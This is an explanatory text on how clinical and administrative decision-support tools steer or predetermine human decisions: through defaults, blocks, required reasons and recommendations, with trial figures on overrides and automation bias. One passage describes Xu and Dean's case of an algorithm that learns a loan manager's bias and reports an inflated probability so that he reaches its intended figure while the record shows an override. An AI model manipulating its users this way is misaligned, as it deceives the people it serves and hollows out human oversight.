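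Calculating a switch fraction requires a first answer, so researchers usually ask participants for one before revealing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists making an independent judgement before seeing the recommendation among the known remedies for rubber-stamping. Participants in most of these studies were therefore probably better protected against rubber-stamping than a doctor whose screen opens with a recommended dose. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were also novices, who may respond differently from people who do the job every day.

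Weight of advice suits numerical decisions. If a doctor plans to give 100 mg, the tool recommends 60 mg and she orders 70 mg, she has moved 30 of the 40 mg towards the advice, a weight of 0.75. An average weight of 0.5 might mean that every doctor moved halfway, or that half of them adopted the tool's dose and the rest ignored it. The tool fixes anyone's decision completely only in the second case. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore considers separately whether people move at all and how far they move if they do.

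The rate of following wrong advice matters most for safety, and researchers use it to study automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The rate leaves out cases where people adopted correct advice just as mechanically. It can also include mistakes that people would have made without the tool. Raees and Papangelis describe two ways to treat a case in which the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer are all wrong. The older method counts it as over-reliance, while a newer one, which ten of the 22 studies use, leaves it out because the person never had to choose between the tool's answer and their own.

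### Facts, options and recommendations

A tool can predetermine a decision through the facts it takes into account, the options it offers and the option it recommends. The stomach-protection tree, for instance, has no question about blood thinners, so whether a patient takes them can't affect its result. Its only options are protection or no protection, though a doctor might prefer to stop the anti-inflammatory drug. It then recommends one of the two.

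*Semi-Structured Decision Processes* (Kaliardos and Hansman, 1999), an engineering report on dividing work between people and machines, describes predetermination as a matter of when a decision gets made. Before the system goes into operation, its designers prescribe how each structured step will be decided. They leave the unstructured steps to whoever operates the system. If a hospital lets doctors override a system's final recommendation, the doctors control the last step, but the designers may already have settled which facts and options the system takes into account.

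The usual measures only compare the tool's recommendation with the final decision. They can't detect the influence of the questions and the list of options, because these stay the same in every case. Imagine a screen for back pain that lists two drugs and recommends one of them. Doctors choose each drug half the time, whichever one the screen recommends. The override rate is 50% and the formula gives zero, so the doctors look entirely independent. When the hospital adds physiotherapy to the list, they choose it for 30% of patients, so leaving it out had determined the treatment of those patients.

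Some theorists would regard the list of options as the real source of power. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* discusses a definition of influence as the degree to which a person can restrict the possible outcomes.

Researchers can still test for dependence here by varying what the tool includes. They can show the list with and without physiotherapy, or the tree with and without the question about blood thinners, and compare the decisions. Fischhoff and colleagues did something similar when they removed branches from their fault tree. But someone first has to think of the missing option, and the people in that experiment were bad at noticing what had been removed.

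### Hard cases

A pharmacist recalculates every dose the software recommends and agrees with 98% of them. She agrees more often than the claims reviewer does, but her decisions depend much less on the tool because her own calculation would have exposed a wrong dose. Checking reduces this dependence only if it can find errors. A pathologist who reads every automated report carefully, but lacks the information to tell which ones are wrong, will still sign whatever the program produces.

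In experiments, people who check advice effectively follow it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed correct AI advice in 67.8% of cases when it was presented one way and 77.4% when it was presented another way. The second presentation also increased how often they followed wrong advice, from 56.2% to 64.6%. It made them more compliant but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

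Heavy dependence on a tool can still be sensible. Guo and colleagues define the appropriate level of reliance by what a rational user would do, and a rational user would adopt the tool's answer in most disagreements if the tool were much more accurate than they were. Predetermination concerns only where a decision came from, so a predetermined decision can be good or bad.

A caseworker may decide to grant a benefit before she uses the software. She then answers its questions so that it recommends granting the benefit, and if it recommends refusal, she goes back and changes an answer. Her decision always matches the final recommendation on record, but the recommendation did not determine it, because she would have reached the same outcome if the software had first recommended something else for the same claimant. Parkes's *Designing Effective Decision Support Using Decisional Guidance*, a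 study of 122 people using software for an insolvency task, distinguishes the point at which users generate a recommendation from the point at which they decide whether to adopt it. The usual measures begin at the second point, when the caseworker has already decided.

To apply the test properly, researchers would have to hold the claimant's real circumstances fixed, rather than the answers the caseworker typed. The tool may still restrict the caseworker. If no combination of answers leads to the result she wants, she has to either depart from the tool openly or give up on that result.

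A tool can determine a decision without recommending anything. Suppose an official has to record why a claimant applied late, and the form lists only illness, bereavement and postal delay, with no space for other reasons. A claimant who fled a violent partner fits none of these, and the official may reject the claim for lack of a valid reason. The formula can't be calculated here because there is no recommendation to vary, but the decision may depend entirely on the list. In Silver's terms, the form is highly restrictive and offers no guidance. Adding the missing reason to the form for a random half of such claims, then comparing decisions between the two halves, would measure how much the list determines.

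A reviewer who approves 2,400 claims in an eight-hour day has 12 seconds for each. Opening a claimant's file takes longer than that, so her decision can depend only on what the screen shows. Speed alone does not prove that she follows the tool, since some errors are obvious at a glance and an experienced reviewer may catch them. But she cannot catch a problem that appears only in the file. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping under this sort of workload.

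A healthy-looking override rate would not establish whether the tool predetermines decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends that organisations also check whether reviewers have the time and authority to decide freely. A more direct test would be to include some claims with recommendations known to be wrong. If the reviewer approves 95 out of 100 of those, and people who see the same claims without a recommendation approve only 10, she is almost certainly following the recommendations. An employer would have to stop the decisions on these test claims before they took effect.

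### Persuasion, nudging and full automation

Persuasion changes what a person believes, usually through reasons or evidence. For example, a tool's explanation that a patient's kidneys clear a drug slowly may persuade the doctor to reduce the dose. She may then follow the recommendation every time, but she can stop if a new test shows that the kidneys are fine, because the reason no longer applies. Nudging arranges the choices, for instance by selecting one in advance, while leaving the others open. Both are ways of influencing a decision, whereas predetermination is the degree to which the result depends on the tool. How much a nudge predetermines can therefore range from very little, when almost everyone overrides it, to nearly everything, when almost nobody notices it.

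If a person would sign any output the tool produces, the results are the same as those of a fully automated system. But the record still lists a human decision-maker, and a claimant who appeals will hear that an official considered the case.

A tool can control a decision even if the person never accepts its recommendation. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, work out mathematically when an algorithm could do this, and call it a "soft" way to implement the algorithm's decision. In one of their examples, a loan manager habitually underestimates high probabilities. If the algorithm reports an 80% chance that an applicant will repay, he treats it as 67%. An algorithm that has learned this habit reports 94% instead, and he arrives at 80%, the figure its designers wanted. Because his figure differs from the one on the screen, the software could log an override, although the algorithm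 determined the result.

This depends on two strong assumptions: the manager knows nothing about the applicant that the algorithm doesn't, and he always reacts to a reported figure in the same way. Xu and Dean also consider a manager who realises what the algorithm is doing and adjusts to it. The algorithm can then convey only a rough range, which he uses to make his own choice.

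## How screens steer: blocked options, required reasons, defaults and recommendations

When a doctor tries to order two drugs that interact, the software may block the order. Another screen lets her continue once she has typed a reason, and a third fills in a suggested dose in advance. Each design makes one decision easier than the others. The designs differ in how much effort it takes to do something else, and in how well researchers have tested them.

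### Restriction and guidance

Much of the vocabulary for these devices comes from Mark Silver. Silver (1988), in *User Perceptions of Decision Support System Restrictiveness*, observed that a decision-support system narrows what a manager can do as well as widening it, because a manager who relies on the system can use only the ways of deciding that it supports. He called this restrictiveness. One example is the form that left an official only three possible reasons for a late claim.

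In Silver's experiment, participants used three systems and ranked them from most to least restrictive. Their rankings overlapped a good deal but also differed substantially, which suggests that one user may not notice a limit that frustrates another.

A designer can restrict which steps are available, what order they come in, or how the user carries them out. *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems* (Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues, 2011) gives examples from sales forecasting, but a prescribing screen could restrict doctors in the same ways. It might leave out a drug, hide the doses until the doctor has entered a kidney test result, or accept only doses between 5 and 20 mg.

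Guidance affects how users choose among the options that remain. *Decisional Guidance for Computer-Based Decision Support* (Silver, 1991) distinguishes deliberate from inadvertent guidance. A hospital that puts its cheapest suitable painkiller at the top of a list to save money is guiding doctors deliberately. If the list is alphabetical, doctors may still choose the first drug more often, although nobody intended that. Parkes quotes Silver's view that a designer who decides against deliberate guidance accepts the effects of inadvertent guidance.

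Deliberate guidance can be informative or suggestive. Informative guidance gives the user relevant material, such as a definition or the patient's latest kidney test, and lets her draw the conclusion. Suggestive guidance recommends what to do, and a tool can offer it at the final choice or when the user answers an earlier question along the path.

How far a designer restricts and guides users depends on what the system is for. Silver (1990), in *Decision Support Systems*, described researchers who agreed that these systems change how people decide but disagreed about the designer's role. Some saw the designer as directing that change, while others saw the change as nondirected, with users free to choose their own approach. Silver set out four strategies for directed change and five for nondirected change, all built from restrictiveness and guidance.

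A hospital that wants doctors to stop prescribing two drugs together can block the order or advise against it. A company that gives its analysts six forecasting methods and a description of each isn't steering them toward any one method, although they still can't use a seventh. Fixed-path tools work almost entirely like the hospital's block, because their designers have chosen every end point.

Effort explains much of how both devices work. *Evaluating the Impact of DSS, Cognitive Effort, and Incentives on Strategy Selection*, which builds on Silver's two notions, argues that tools influence behaviour by changing how much effort each way of deciding takes. On this view, a block that a doctor can lift with a telephone call and a dose that she can type over differ mainly in how much effort it takes to override them.

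### Blocking the order

A hard stop is the most difficult of these designs to override. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues tested one in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed.

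The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to two groups. In one, the software blocked an order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, says the researchers deliberately made certification inconvenient, and calls the device a "nearly hard stop". In the other group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals.

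The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the block and 20 of 148 (13.5%) without it. At the rate without the block, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have had the desired response, so the block accounts for roughly 85 additional withheld orders.

But four patients in the group with the block got a drug they needed too late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. That is about one delay for every 21 additional orders withheld. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months. The board had at first refused to approve the trial because its members thought the block would so obviously work that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

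The rate of delays is uncertain because it rests on only four cases, and most of the 1,981 clinicians cannot have seen any of the 342 alerts. The main result concerns orders rather than bleeding, so it shows that the block changed what clinicians did, but not whether patients were better off.

Many hospitals use blocks of graded strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied one such system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The software compares every outpatient prescription with rules drawn from package inserts, guidelines and past prescriptions. In 2024 it flagged 123,914 prescriptions, just under 5% of the total, and doctors did not issue about a third of those. What the doctor had to do depended on the level of the alert:

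| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share not issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or type a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The figure for mandatory alerts mostly reflects the software's design, because the doctor had no other way forward. The other two rows reflect more of the doctors' own choices. Doctors ignored almost every reminder but complied with more than half of the warnings, although they could usually have overridden a warning by typing a reason.

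The table does not isolate the effect of a stronger alert, however, because the hospital set the levels by type of error, not at random. It had downgraded most alerts about using a drug for an unapproved condition to reminders, and doctors withdrew only 1.7% of those prescriptions. Alerts about dose or frequency were mostly warnings, and doctors withdrew 67.8% of those prescriptions. A doctor who prescribes a drug for an unapproved condition probably means to, whereas a wrong dose may well be a slip that she is glad to correct. If the hospital had turned its reminders into warnings, doctors would presumably have withdrawn a larger share of those prescriptions, but perhaps nowhere near 54%.

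### Requiring a reason

Many designers regard a required reason as a compromise, because users can still override the advice but have to explain why. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) compared 162 randomised trials of clinical tools to find features that the successful tools shared. Tools that required a reason for overriding advice had 11.23 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 1.98 to 63.72).

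If half of all tools without the feature succeeded, an odds ratio of 11.23 would mean a success rate of about 92% for tools that require reasons. The lower end of the interval would give 66% and the upper end 98%.

An interval this wide usually means that the result depends on a few trials. Suppose, as an invented example, that 12 of the 162 tools required reasons and 11 of those succeeded, while 75 of the other 150 did. The odds ratio would be 11, but if two of the 11 had narrowly failed, it would be 3. A tool could easily be classed as either effective or ineffective, because Roshanov and colleagues based the label on whether it had improved its main outcome, or at least half of its secondary ones. A tool that changed the care of 3% of patients could count as a success just like one that changed the care of 30%.

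The analysis also compares different tools in different hospitals. A hospital that makes doctors justify their overrides may also have better software, more pharmacists or managers who follow up, and any of these could explain its tool's success. Roshanov and colleagues adjusted for several other features, and the result held up under different statistical methods, but they could adjust only for what the trials had recorded.

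*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) gives a later and far more modest estimate. Across 122 trials, the share of patients who received the recommended care rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points. The gain was 4.8 points larger for tools that required a reason than for tools that did not, but the interval ran from 0.1 to 9.6, so the effect may be close to zero or close to ten points. The study also tested each feature separately, and its final model, which considered several features together, did not include this one.

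Trials that compare two versions of the same tool avoid most of these problems. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) covers 66 such trials of various features. In the one trial that tested a required response and adjusted for initial differences between the groups, clinicians followed the recommended practice 0.1 percentage points more often with the requirement. In three others without this adjustment, the median difference was a decrease of 2 percentage points with the requirement.

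Van de Velde and colleagues rated this evidence as low in certainty. They included tools that required users to respond to the advice but not necessarily to write a reason, and they excluded tools whose advice was compulsory. Still, it is the most direct evidence there is, and it doesn't support anything like an elevenfold effect. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* nevertheless repeated the 2013 finding in 2025.

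How reasons are handled after someone enters them may also matter. In Shanghai, doctors entered reasons for 25,844 of the flagged prescriptions, and 97% of these prescriptions went ahead. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them the prescription and the reason, and the prescription went through unless they objected within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions in the year, and time ran out in about a fifth of those cases. They disapproved of 220. The doctor rejected the pharmacist's verdict in 60 of these cases, and 58 of the 60 prescriptions were issued.

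Requiring a reason that hardly anybody reads mainly adds a little work, but stopping to write it may lead the doctor to notice her mistake. Paul Goodwin, a forecasting researcher, tested this idea in an experiment published in 2000, which he and his colleagues summarise in a later paper. People who had to give reasons for adjusting a computer's sales forecast made fewer unnecessary adjustments and just as many useful ones. Requiring people only to say whether they wanted to adjust the forecast also reduced unnecessary adjustments.

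Goodwin's result is more encouraging than the hospital trials because having to type a reason discouraged bad departures but not good ones, which suggests that the requirement was more than a nuisance. But his forecasters were not under the time pressure of a ward round, where a doctor with eight patients waiting may type "clinically indicated" without thinking.

### Filling in the answer beforehand

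A default is an answer the software enters in advance and the user can change. Changing it takes a few keystrokes, so a default is much weaker than a block, and it produces no warning that might annoy the user.

Hospitals in the United States have used defaults to reduce prescriptions of opioid painkillers. *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions* describes a health system that lowered the number of pills its software filled in by default. Over the next five years, the average opioid prescription after surgery shrank by 35%. Some of that reduction would probably have happened without the new default. In Connecticut, which the study uses for comparison, the number of opioid prescriptions fell by 20% between 2017 and 2021, and the share of high-dose prescriptions dropped from 8% to 2%.

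A randomised trial gives a better idea of how much a default does by itself. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* covered 21,331 prescriptions at 32 primary care sites and four emergency departments. Where the software filled in ten tablets, the share of prescriptions for ten tablets or fewer was 7.6 percentage points higher. Patients' use of health services did not differ significantly, so there was no clear sign that the smaller prescriptions led more of them to seek further care. The direction of the effect fits the review *Experiences and Outcomes of Using e-Prescribing for Opioids*, in which six of the eight articles on default order sets reported lower doses.

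Defaults can also steer people towards mistakes. At the Shanghai hospital, the ordering software filled in "2" as the single dose of mometasone, a nasal spray for allergies. The "2" meant two sprays in each nostril, the adult dose, but children aged 3 to 11 should get one in each. Doctors who left the default in place for these children therefore prescribed twice the right amount. The review software treated the "2" as the total for both nostrils, the correct dose for a child, so it displayed no alert.

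From January to March 2024, the software flagged between two and four wrong doses of the spray a month. Pharmacists discovered the mismatch and corrected the rule in April, and in May the software flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors did not issue 85% of the prescriptions flagged for this reason. Thousands of doctors' orders are unlikely to have reflected a considered view that young children need an adult dose. This was inadvertent guidance in Silver's sense, and Tang and colleagues would not have found it by counting overrides, because there had been no warning to override.

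The correction also raised the hospital's overall success rate, the share of flagged prescriptions that doctors withheld, from 22% in March to 40% in May. If the yearly rate of 85% for the spray also held in May, the rate for all other flagged prescriptions that month was about 24%. The overall rate rose mostly because the software had started to catch a common error that doctors were happy to correct, and hardly because the alerts had become more persuasive.

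### Recommending an answer

Recommendations leave every option open, and users can ignore them freely. Whether they help seems to depend on the task. *On the effectiveness of decisional guidance* (Montazemi, Wang and colleagues, 1996) reports two experiments with 282 participants in all, who had to work out what a problem consisted of before solving it. On the simpler task, people who received suggestive guidance did significantly better than those who received informative guidance. On the more complex task, people with informative guidance did best, and those with suggestive guidance did no better than people who had only pencil and paper.

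One plausible explanation is that designers can anticipate a simple problem well enough to suggest the right step, but are more likely to miss something in a complex one. Fixed paths would then be less reliable in the cases where users need the most help. Another is that people stop looking for themselves once they have a suggestion, which does little harm when there is not much to find.

People may also learn less from suggestive guidance. Goodwin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose a forecasting model. With suggestive guidance, they made the best decisions, took the least time and were most satisfied, but they learned more about the subject from informative guidance. An organisation that expects its staff to catch the tool's mistakes needs them to keep learning.

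Parkes tested guidance inside a question-by-question tool, which makes her experiment especially relevant to fixed paths. Her participants, most of them novices in their twenties, read about a company in financial trouble and decided whether to close it or let it keep trading. Three experts had all recommended closing it. The participants then answered a series of on-screen questions, and the software turned their answers into a recommendation.

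In one version, the software also suggested answers. For example, it asked whether there was enough money to pay the insolvency practitioner and whether anyone was likely to challenge the practitioner's claim to payment. It then used the replies to suggest an answer to the broader question of whether the practitioner would get paid. A second version offered definitions instead, and a third offered no guidance.

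| Share choosing or recommending closure | Suggested answers | Definitions | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's decision before using the tool | 72.1% | 53.7% | 47.4% |
| Tool's recommendation | 95.3% | 70.7% | 57.9% |
| Participant's decision after using the tool | 79.1% | 61.0% | 57.9% |

All three versions used the same decision model, but the suggestions along the path had a large effect on the final recommendation. Even after Parkes controlled for participants' prior views, people who saw the suggestions had nearly 13 times the odds of receiving the experts' recommendation.

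The effect on the final decision was much smaller, if there was any. The group with suggested answers ended up closest to the experts, but it had also started closest. The number choosing closure rose by three among its 43 members, by three among the 41 people given definitions, and by four among the 38 given no guidance. Parkes found no significant difference between the groups' final decisions. Several people chose to let the company trade despite a recommendation to close it.

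The suggestions in that experiment happened to point towards the experts' answer, but recommendations can also steer people away from it. *Assessing the Credibility of Decisional Guidance Delivered by Information Systems* (Hardin, Looney and Moody, 2017) reports two studies of repeated risky choices in which both aggressive and cautious advice influenced what participants did. The advice had less influence on participants who saw signs that it had low credibility. They took more risk after cautious advice and less after aggressive advice.

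Van de Velde and colleagues found little difference between clinical tools that state a recommendation and otherwise similar tools that do not. In the one trial that adjusted for baseline differences, clinicians' adherence was 0.4 percentage points lower with a recommendation. Whether advice appeared automatically mattered more. Across three trials, adherence was a median of 22 percentage points higher with automatic advice than with advice clinicians had to request, although the evidence was of low certainty.

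### When restriction backfires

Few researchers have compared restriction and guidance directly. When Goodwin and colleagues designed their 2011 experiment, they knew of only one earlier study that had, and its participants were undergraduates. They chose a task that many companies struggle with, in which a computer forecasts next month's sales and a manager may adjust the figure. Managers make many small adjustments, often because they see patterns in random variation, and these tend to waste time or make the forecast worse. Large adjustments help more often, because they usually reflect information missing from the computer's forecast, such as a coming sales promotion.

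Participants played a forecaster at a company that supplies supermarkets. They made 41 monthly forecasts, nine of them for months with a promotion. The computer's forecast did not account for promotions. A message board showed details of each promotion and, occasionally, rumours from colleagues. When the rumours pointed in one direction, that direction was right only 62.5% of the time.

The researchers assigned participants at random to three groups. For the first group, the software rejected any adjustment below a certain size and showed a message that adjustments were permitted only for major factors. They could then accept the computer's forecast or try a larger change. The second group received advice when they departed from what the designers thought best, which was to adjust the forecast in promotion months and otherwise leave it alone. The third group worked without restrictions or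 advice.

Neither device made the forecasts more accurate, and the restriction made them less accurate overall. It reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also discouraged useful ones and led some people to make adjustments that were too large. Suppose the software rejects changes of 20 units or less, and a forecaster wants to add 12 because of a rumour. She can give up or enter 21. If she enters 21 and the rumour is false, the restriction has turned an error of 12 units into one of 21.

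People often ignored the guidance, but it led them to use the system more sensibly. They also found it less acceptable than the restriction, which surprised the researchers. Earlier work that Parkes cites had found users welcome guidance as long as it does not restrict them. Perhaps people mind a fixed rule less than being told, month after month, that they are about to make a mistake.

Users' preferences are a poor guide to design. In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) had people adjust forecasts based on real Walmart sales. One version of the software displayed only the forecast, and participants were most satisfied with it. A second version broke the forecast down into a trend, weekly and yearly cycles and special events, which reduced harmful adjustments. A third let people change those components themselves and led to the worst adjustments overall.

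### The price of leaving the path

The hospital studies mostly define success as agreement with the tool. Strom and colleagues counted withheld orders, Tang and colleagues counted prescriptions that broke the software's own rules, and Kwan and colleagues counted patients who received the care the tool recommended. By these measures, a feature that makes it harder to depart from the tool's advice will tend to look good even if it discourages justified departures as much as careless ones.

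An invented example shows what this can hide. Suppose a hospital's software displays 100 alerts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong for the particular patient. The hospital tries three devices:

| Device | Right alerts followed | Wrong alerts followed | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that the doctor can dismiss | 40 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 44% |
| Required reason | 60 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 64% |
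| Block that takes a telephone call to lift | 76 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 92% |

The block would do better than the required reason in a trial that measured compliance, because it gets doctors to follow 16 more of the right alerts and 12 more of the wrong ones. But the required reason is the better choice if following a wrong alert does more than a third more harm than ignoring a right one. The first two rows follow the pattern in Goodwin's 2000 experiment, where requiring reasons deterred unnecessary departures but not useful ones. Nobody has shown that required reasons have the same effect on a hospital ward.

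Designers can also make the recommended action easier instead of making departures harder. In the analysis by Kwan and colleagues, tools that let clinicians carry out the advice on the same screen had an effect 4.4 percentage points larger than tools that did not (0.9 to 7.9). This is almost the same as the figure for required reasons and a little more certain. Such tools spare doctors the annoyance of a block. But if accepting the advice takes one click and entering an alternative takes two minutes, departing from the advice is still harder, and a hurried doctor may accept wrong advice as readily as right advice.

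After the trial, Strom's hospitals had to decide how to handle orders that combined warfarin with the antibiotic. About 300 of their patients a year receive both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some people who have HIV. When the results came out, the hospitals' software prompted a pharmacist to call about each such order and discuss whether to change it. This takes up a pharmacist's time, and it closely resembles the arrangement in the trial under which clinicians gave the desired response to only 13.5% of alerts.

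## How far clinical tools change what clinicians do

Two sets of findings about clinical decision support are hard to reconcile. In trials with real patients, the average tool changes the care of about six patients in a hundred, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings they see. In experiments where the advice is deliberately wrong, participants, including experienced specialists, often follow it in at least half of the cases. Much of the conflict, but not all of it, arises because the two kinds of study measure different things.

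### The average effect in trials

Kwan and colleagues give the best estimate of the average effect. They gathered trials that compared an on-screen tool with usual care. Most of these assigned the tool at random, and a few used an arbitrary rule such as odd or even patient numbers. The 122 trials with usable data covered 1,203,053 patients and 10,790 clinicians. For each trial, they calculated how much the tool raised the share of patients who received the care it recommended, such as a vaccination, a blood test or a different drug.

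The tools raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6). In the median control group, that share was 39.4%, so a typical tool would raise it to about 45%, and more than half of patients would still not receive the recommended care. Even when the researchers used only the best result from each trial, the average rise was only 8.5 points.

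Patients' health changed even less. In the thirty trials that reported outcomes such as whether a patient's blood pressure reached its target, the median improvement was 0.3 percentage points. In at least a quarter of these trials, patients did slightly worse with the tool. It is normal for health to improve somewhat less than care, since many patients who get a recommended test or drug would have been fine without it.

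The tools' effects also varied widely around the average. In the most successful quarter of trials, the share of patients who received recommended care rose by 10 to 62 percentage points. Tools for treating children did much better than others, and tools used where few patients had been getting the recommended care did somewhat better. But these two factors explained little of the variation between trials, and Kwan and colleagues could not say what made the best tools work.

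An average over all eligible patients understates the effect a tool has when clinicians use it. Without the tool, about 61 patients in 100 would not have received the recommended care, and it could make a difference only for them. For many of these patients, the clinician may never have looked at the advice. *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?* (Kouri, Yamada and colleagues, 2022) examined 55 studies of tools that clinicians were free to ignore. Clinicians used them on 34.2% of possible occasions (23.2% to 47.1%).

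That figure may not be typical, because only 12.4% of otherwise eligible studies reported how often clinicians used the tool. Clinicians used a tool more often when its developers had formally checked that it could get good patient data, and when the developers had dealt with other obstacles to the intended change, such as a drug's price.

Together, the two reviews give a rough idea of how often a tool changes a decision when clinicians use it. If they use it for 34% of the 61 patients, that is about 21. If about six of those 21 receive care they would otherwise have missed, the tool changed the decision for roughly 28% of them. This is only an illustration, because the two reviews cover different trials. Still, the 28% is close to the 34% of disagreements in which people switched to correct AI advice in Berger and colleagues' data sets.

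### Overrides and alert fatigue

Doctors often override alerts that interrupt them. Low use can't explain this, since they have to respond to such an alert before they can go on. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 drug-allergy alerts at a university hospital in Alabama in 2023, of which prescribers overrode 98.9%. The paper cites an earlier review that found override rates between 44% and 97% for alerts of this kind.

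Most of the overrides in Alabama were probably right. Only 9.7% of the alerts were for the same drug listed in the patient's allergy record, and the rest were for a related one. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug at the hospital, and in 52% they had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Many of the recorded "allergies" were side effects such as nausea. Masud and colleagues presume that patients who had taken a drug before could tolerate it, but did not check what happened after each earlier dose.

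In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025) examined 1,799 medication alerts for 160 patients at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. Pairs of pharmacists assessed 647 of them, including all those that the software classed as severe. They considered 535 factually correct, but only 105 relevant to the patient. For example, taking the heart drugs candesartan and spironolactone together can raise potassium to dangerous levels, but a warning about this is of little use if the patient's potassium is normal.

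Bauer and colleagues report that 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) were both correct and relevant, but nobody assessed most of the alerts. Among those that the pharmacists did assess, the share was 16%, so a doctor who handled them all perfectly would still have overridden 84%. The hospital had already switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check to reduce unnecessary alerts.

When five in six warnings don't matter, doctors are likely to develop alert fatigue and may dismiss the one that does matter before taking in what it says. Physicians in Alabama told the researchers informally that they often know when a false alarm is coming and pick a meaningless reason for dismissing it, such as the one already selected. The most common recorded reason, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", is therefore weak evidence that physicians took precautions.

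The pattern of overrides in Alabama also suggests habit. A doctor who weighed each alert would presumably override less often when the patient had no record of receiving the drug, or when the recorded reaction was life-threatening. But doctors overrode 98.8% of alerts for patients with no such record and 98.9% for the others. They overrode 98.5% of alerts for life-threatening reactions and 98.9% for milder ones. So the patients' earlier use of the drugs may explain why most overrides did no harm, but apparently not why the doctors made them. However, the doctors may have known things missing from the hospital's records, such as a drug that a patient had taken at home.

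Doctors can be far more selective. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, studied 2,361 alerts at Sanford Health, an American hospital group. These alerts appeared when a patient had a gene variant that slows the breakdown of ibuprofen and similar drugs. Doctors accepted 62.6% of them overall:

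| Patient's last prescription for such a drug | Alerts accepted |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1% |
| More than 409 days earlier | 70.8% |
| Within 409 days | 25.1% |

A patient who has taken ibuprofen for a year without trouble is a different case from one who has never taken it, and the doctors evidently treated the two differently. The researchers picked the 409-day limit because it separated accepted from overridden alerts well, so the gap between the last two rows may be somewhat too large. The alerts also removed the drug by default, which made them easy to accept.

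An alert can change what doctors do even if they often override it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at 15 primary care clinics of an alert that recommended drugs and tests for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. In the comparison group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not show it. Doctors who saw the alert overrode it 59.6% of the time and postponed it another 14.6%. Yet they ordered the recommended care more often than doctors in the comparison group (49.9% against 34.6%).

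Doctors most often overrode the alert because they planned to measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient. Many probably did so and then placed the order outside the alert. The alert's effect was more than twice the average that Kwan and colleagues found, although anyone judging it by its override rate would have thought it a failure.

The alert also led to some seemingly unintended orders. In four cases, patients pointed out an error in their drug orders, and the researchers concluded that the doctors had apparently placed these orders by mistake. One patient found a blood pressure drug on their list that they had never taken.

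### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. Alert fatigue leads to a different failure, in which a doctor dismisses a real problem that the tool flagged.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested for both errors in one experiment (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case came with a list of drugs to prescribe, one of which was always dangerous for that patient. In three cases the software correctly warned about the dangerous drug. In another three it missed that drug and warned about a safe one instead. In the remaining three it checked nothing, and the students knew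 this.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The column without alerts shows that students caught the dangerous drug in about half of the cases on their own. When the software flagged the wrong drug, they caught the dangerous one in fewer than a quarter. The researchers had told them that alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always double-check with the drug reference on the screen.

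The students also benefited from trusting the software. Correct alerts cut the share of dangerous drugs they missed by 41 percentage points, while wrong alerts raised it by 29. On that measure alone, the software would do more good than harm if it were right in just over 41% of cases. If leaving out a safe drug is as bad as missing a dangerous one, the software would have to be right in about two thirds of cases.

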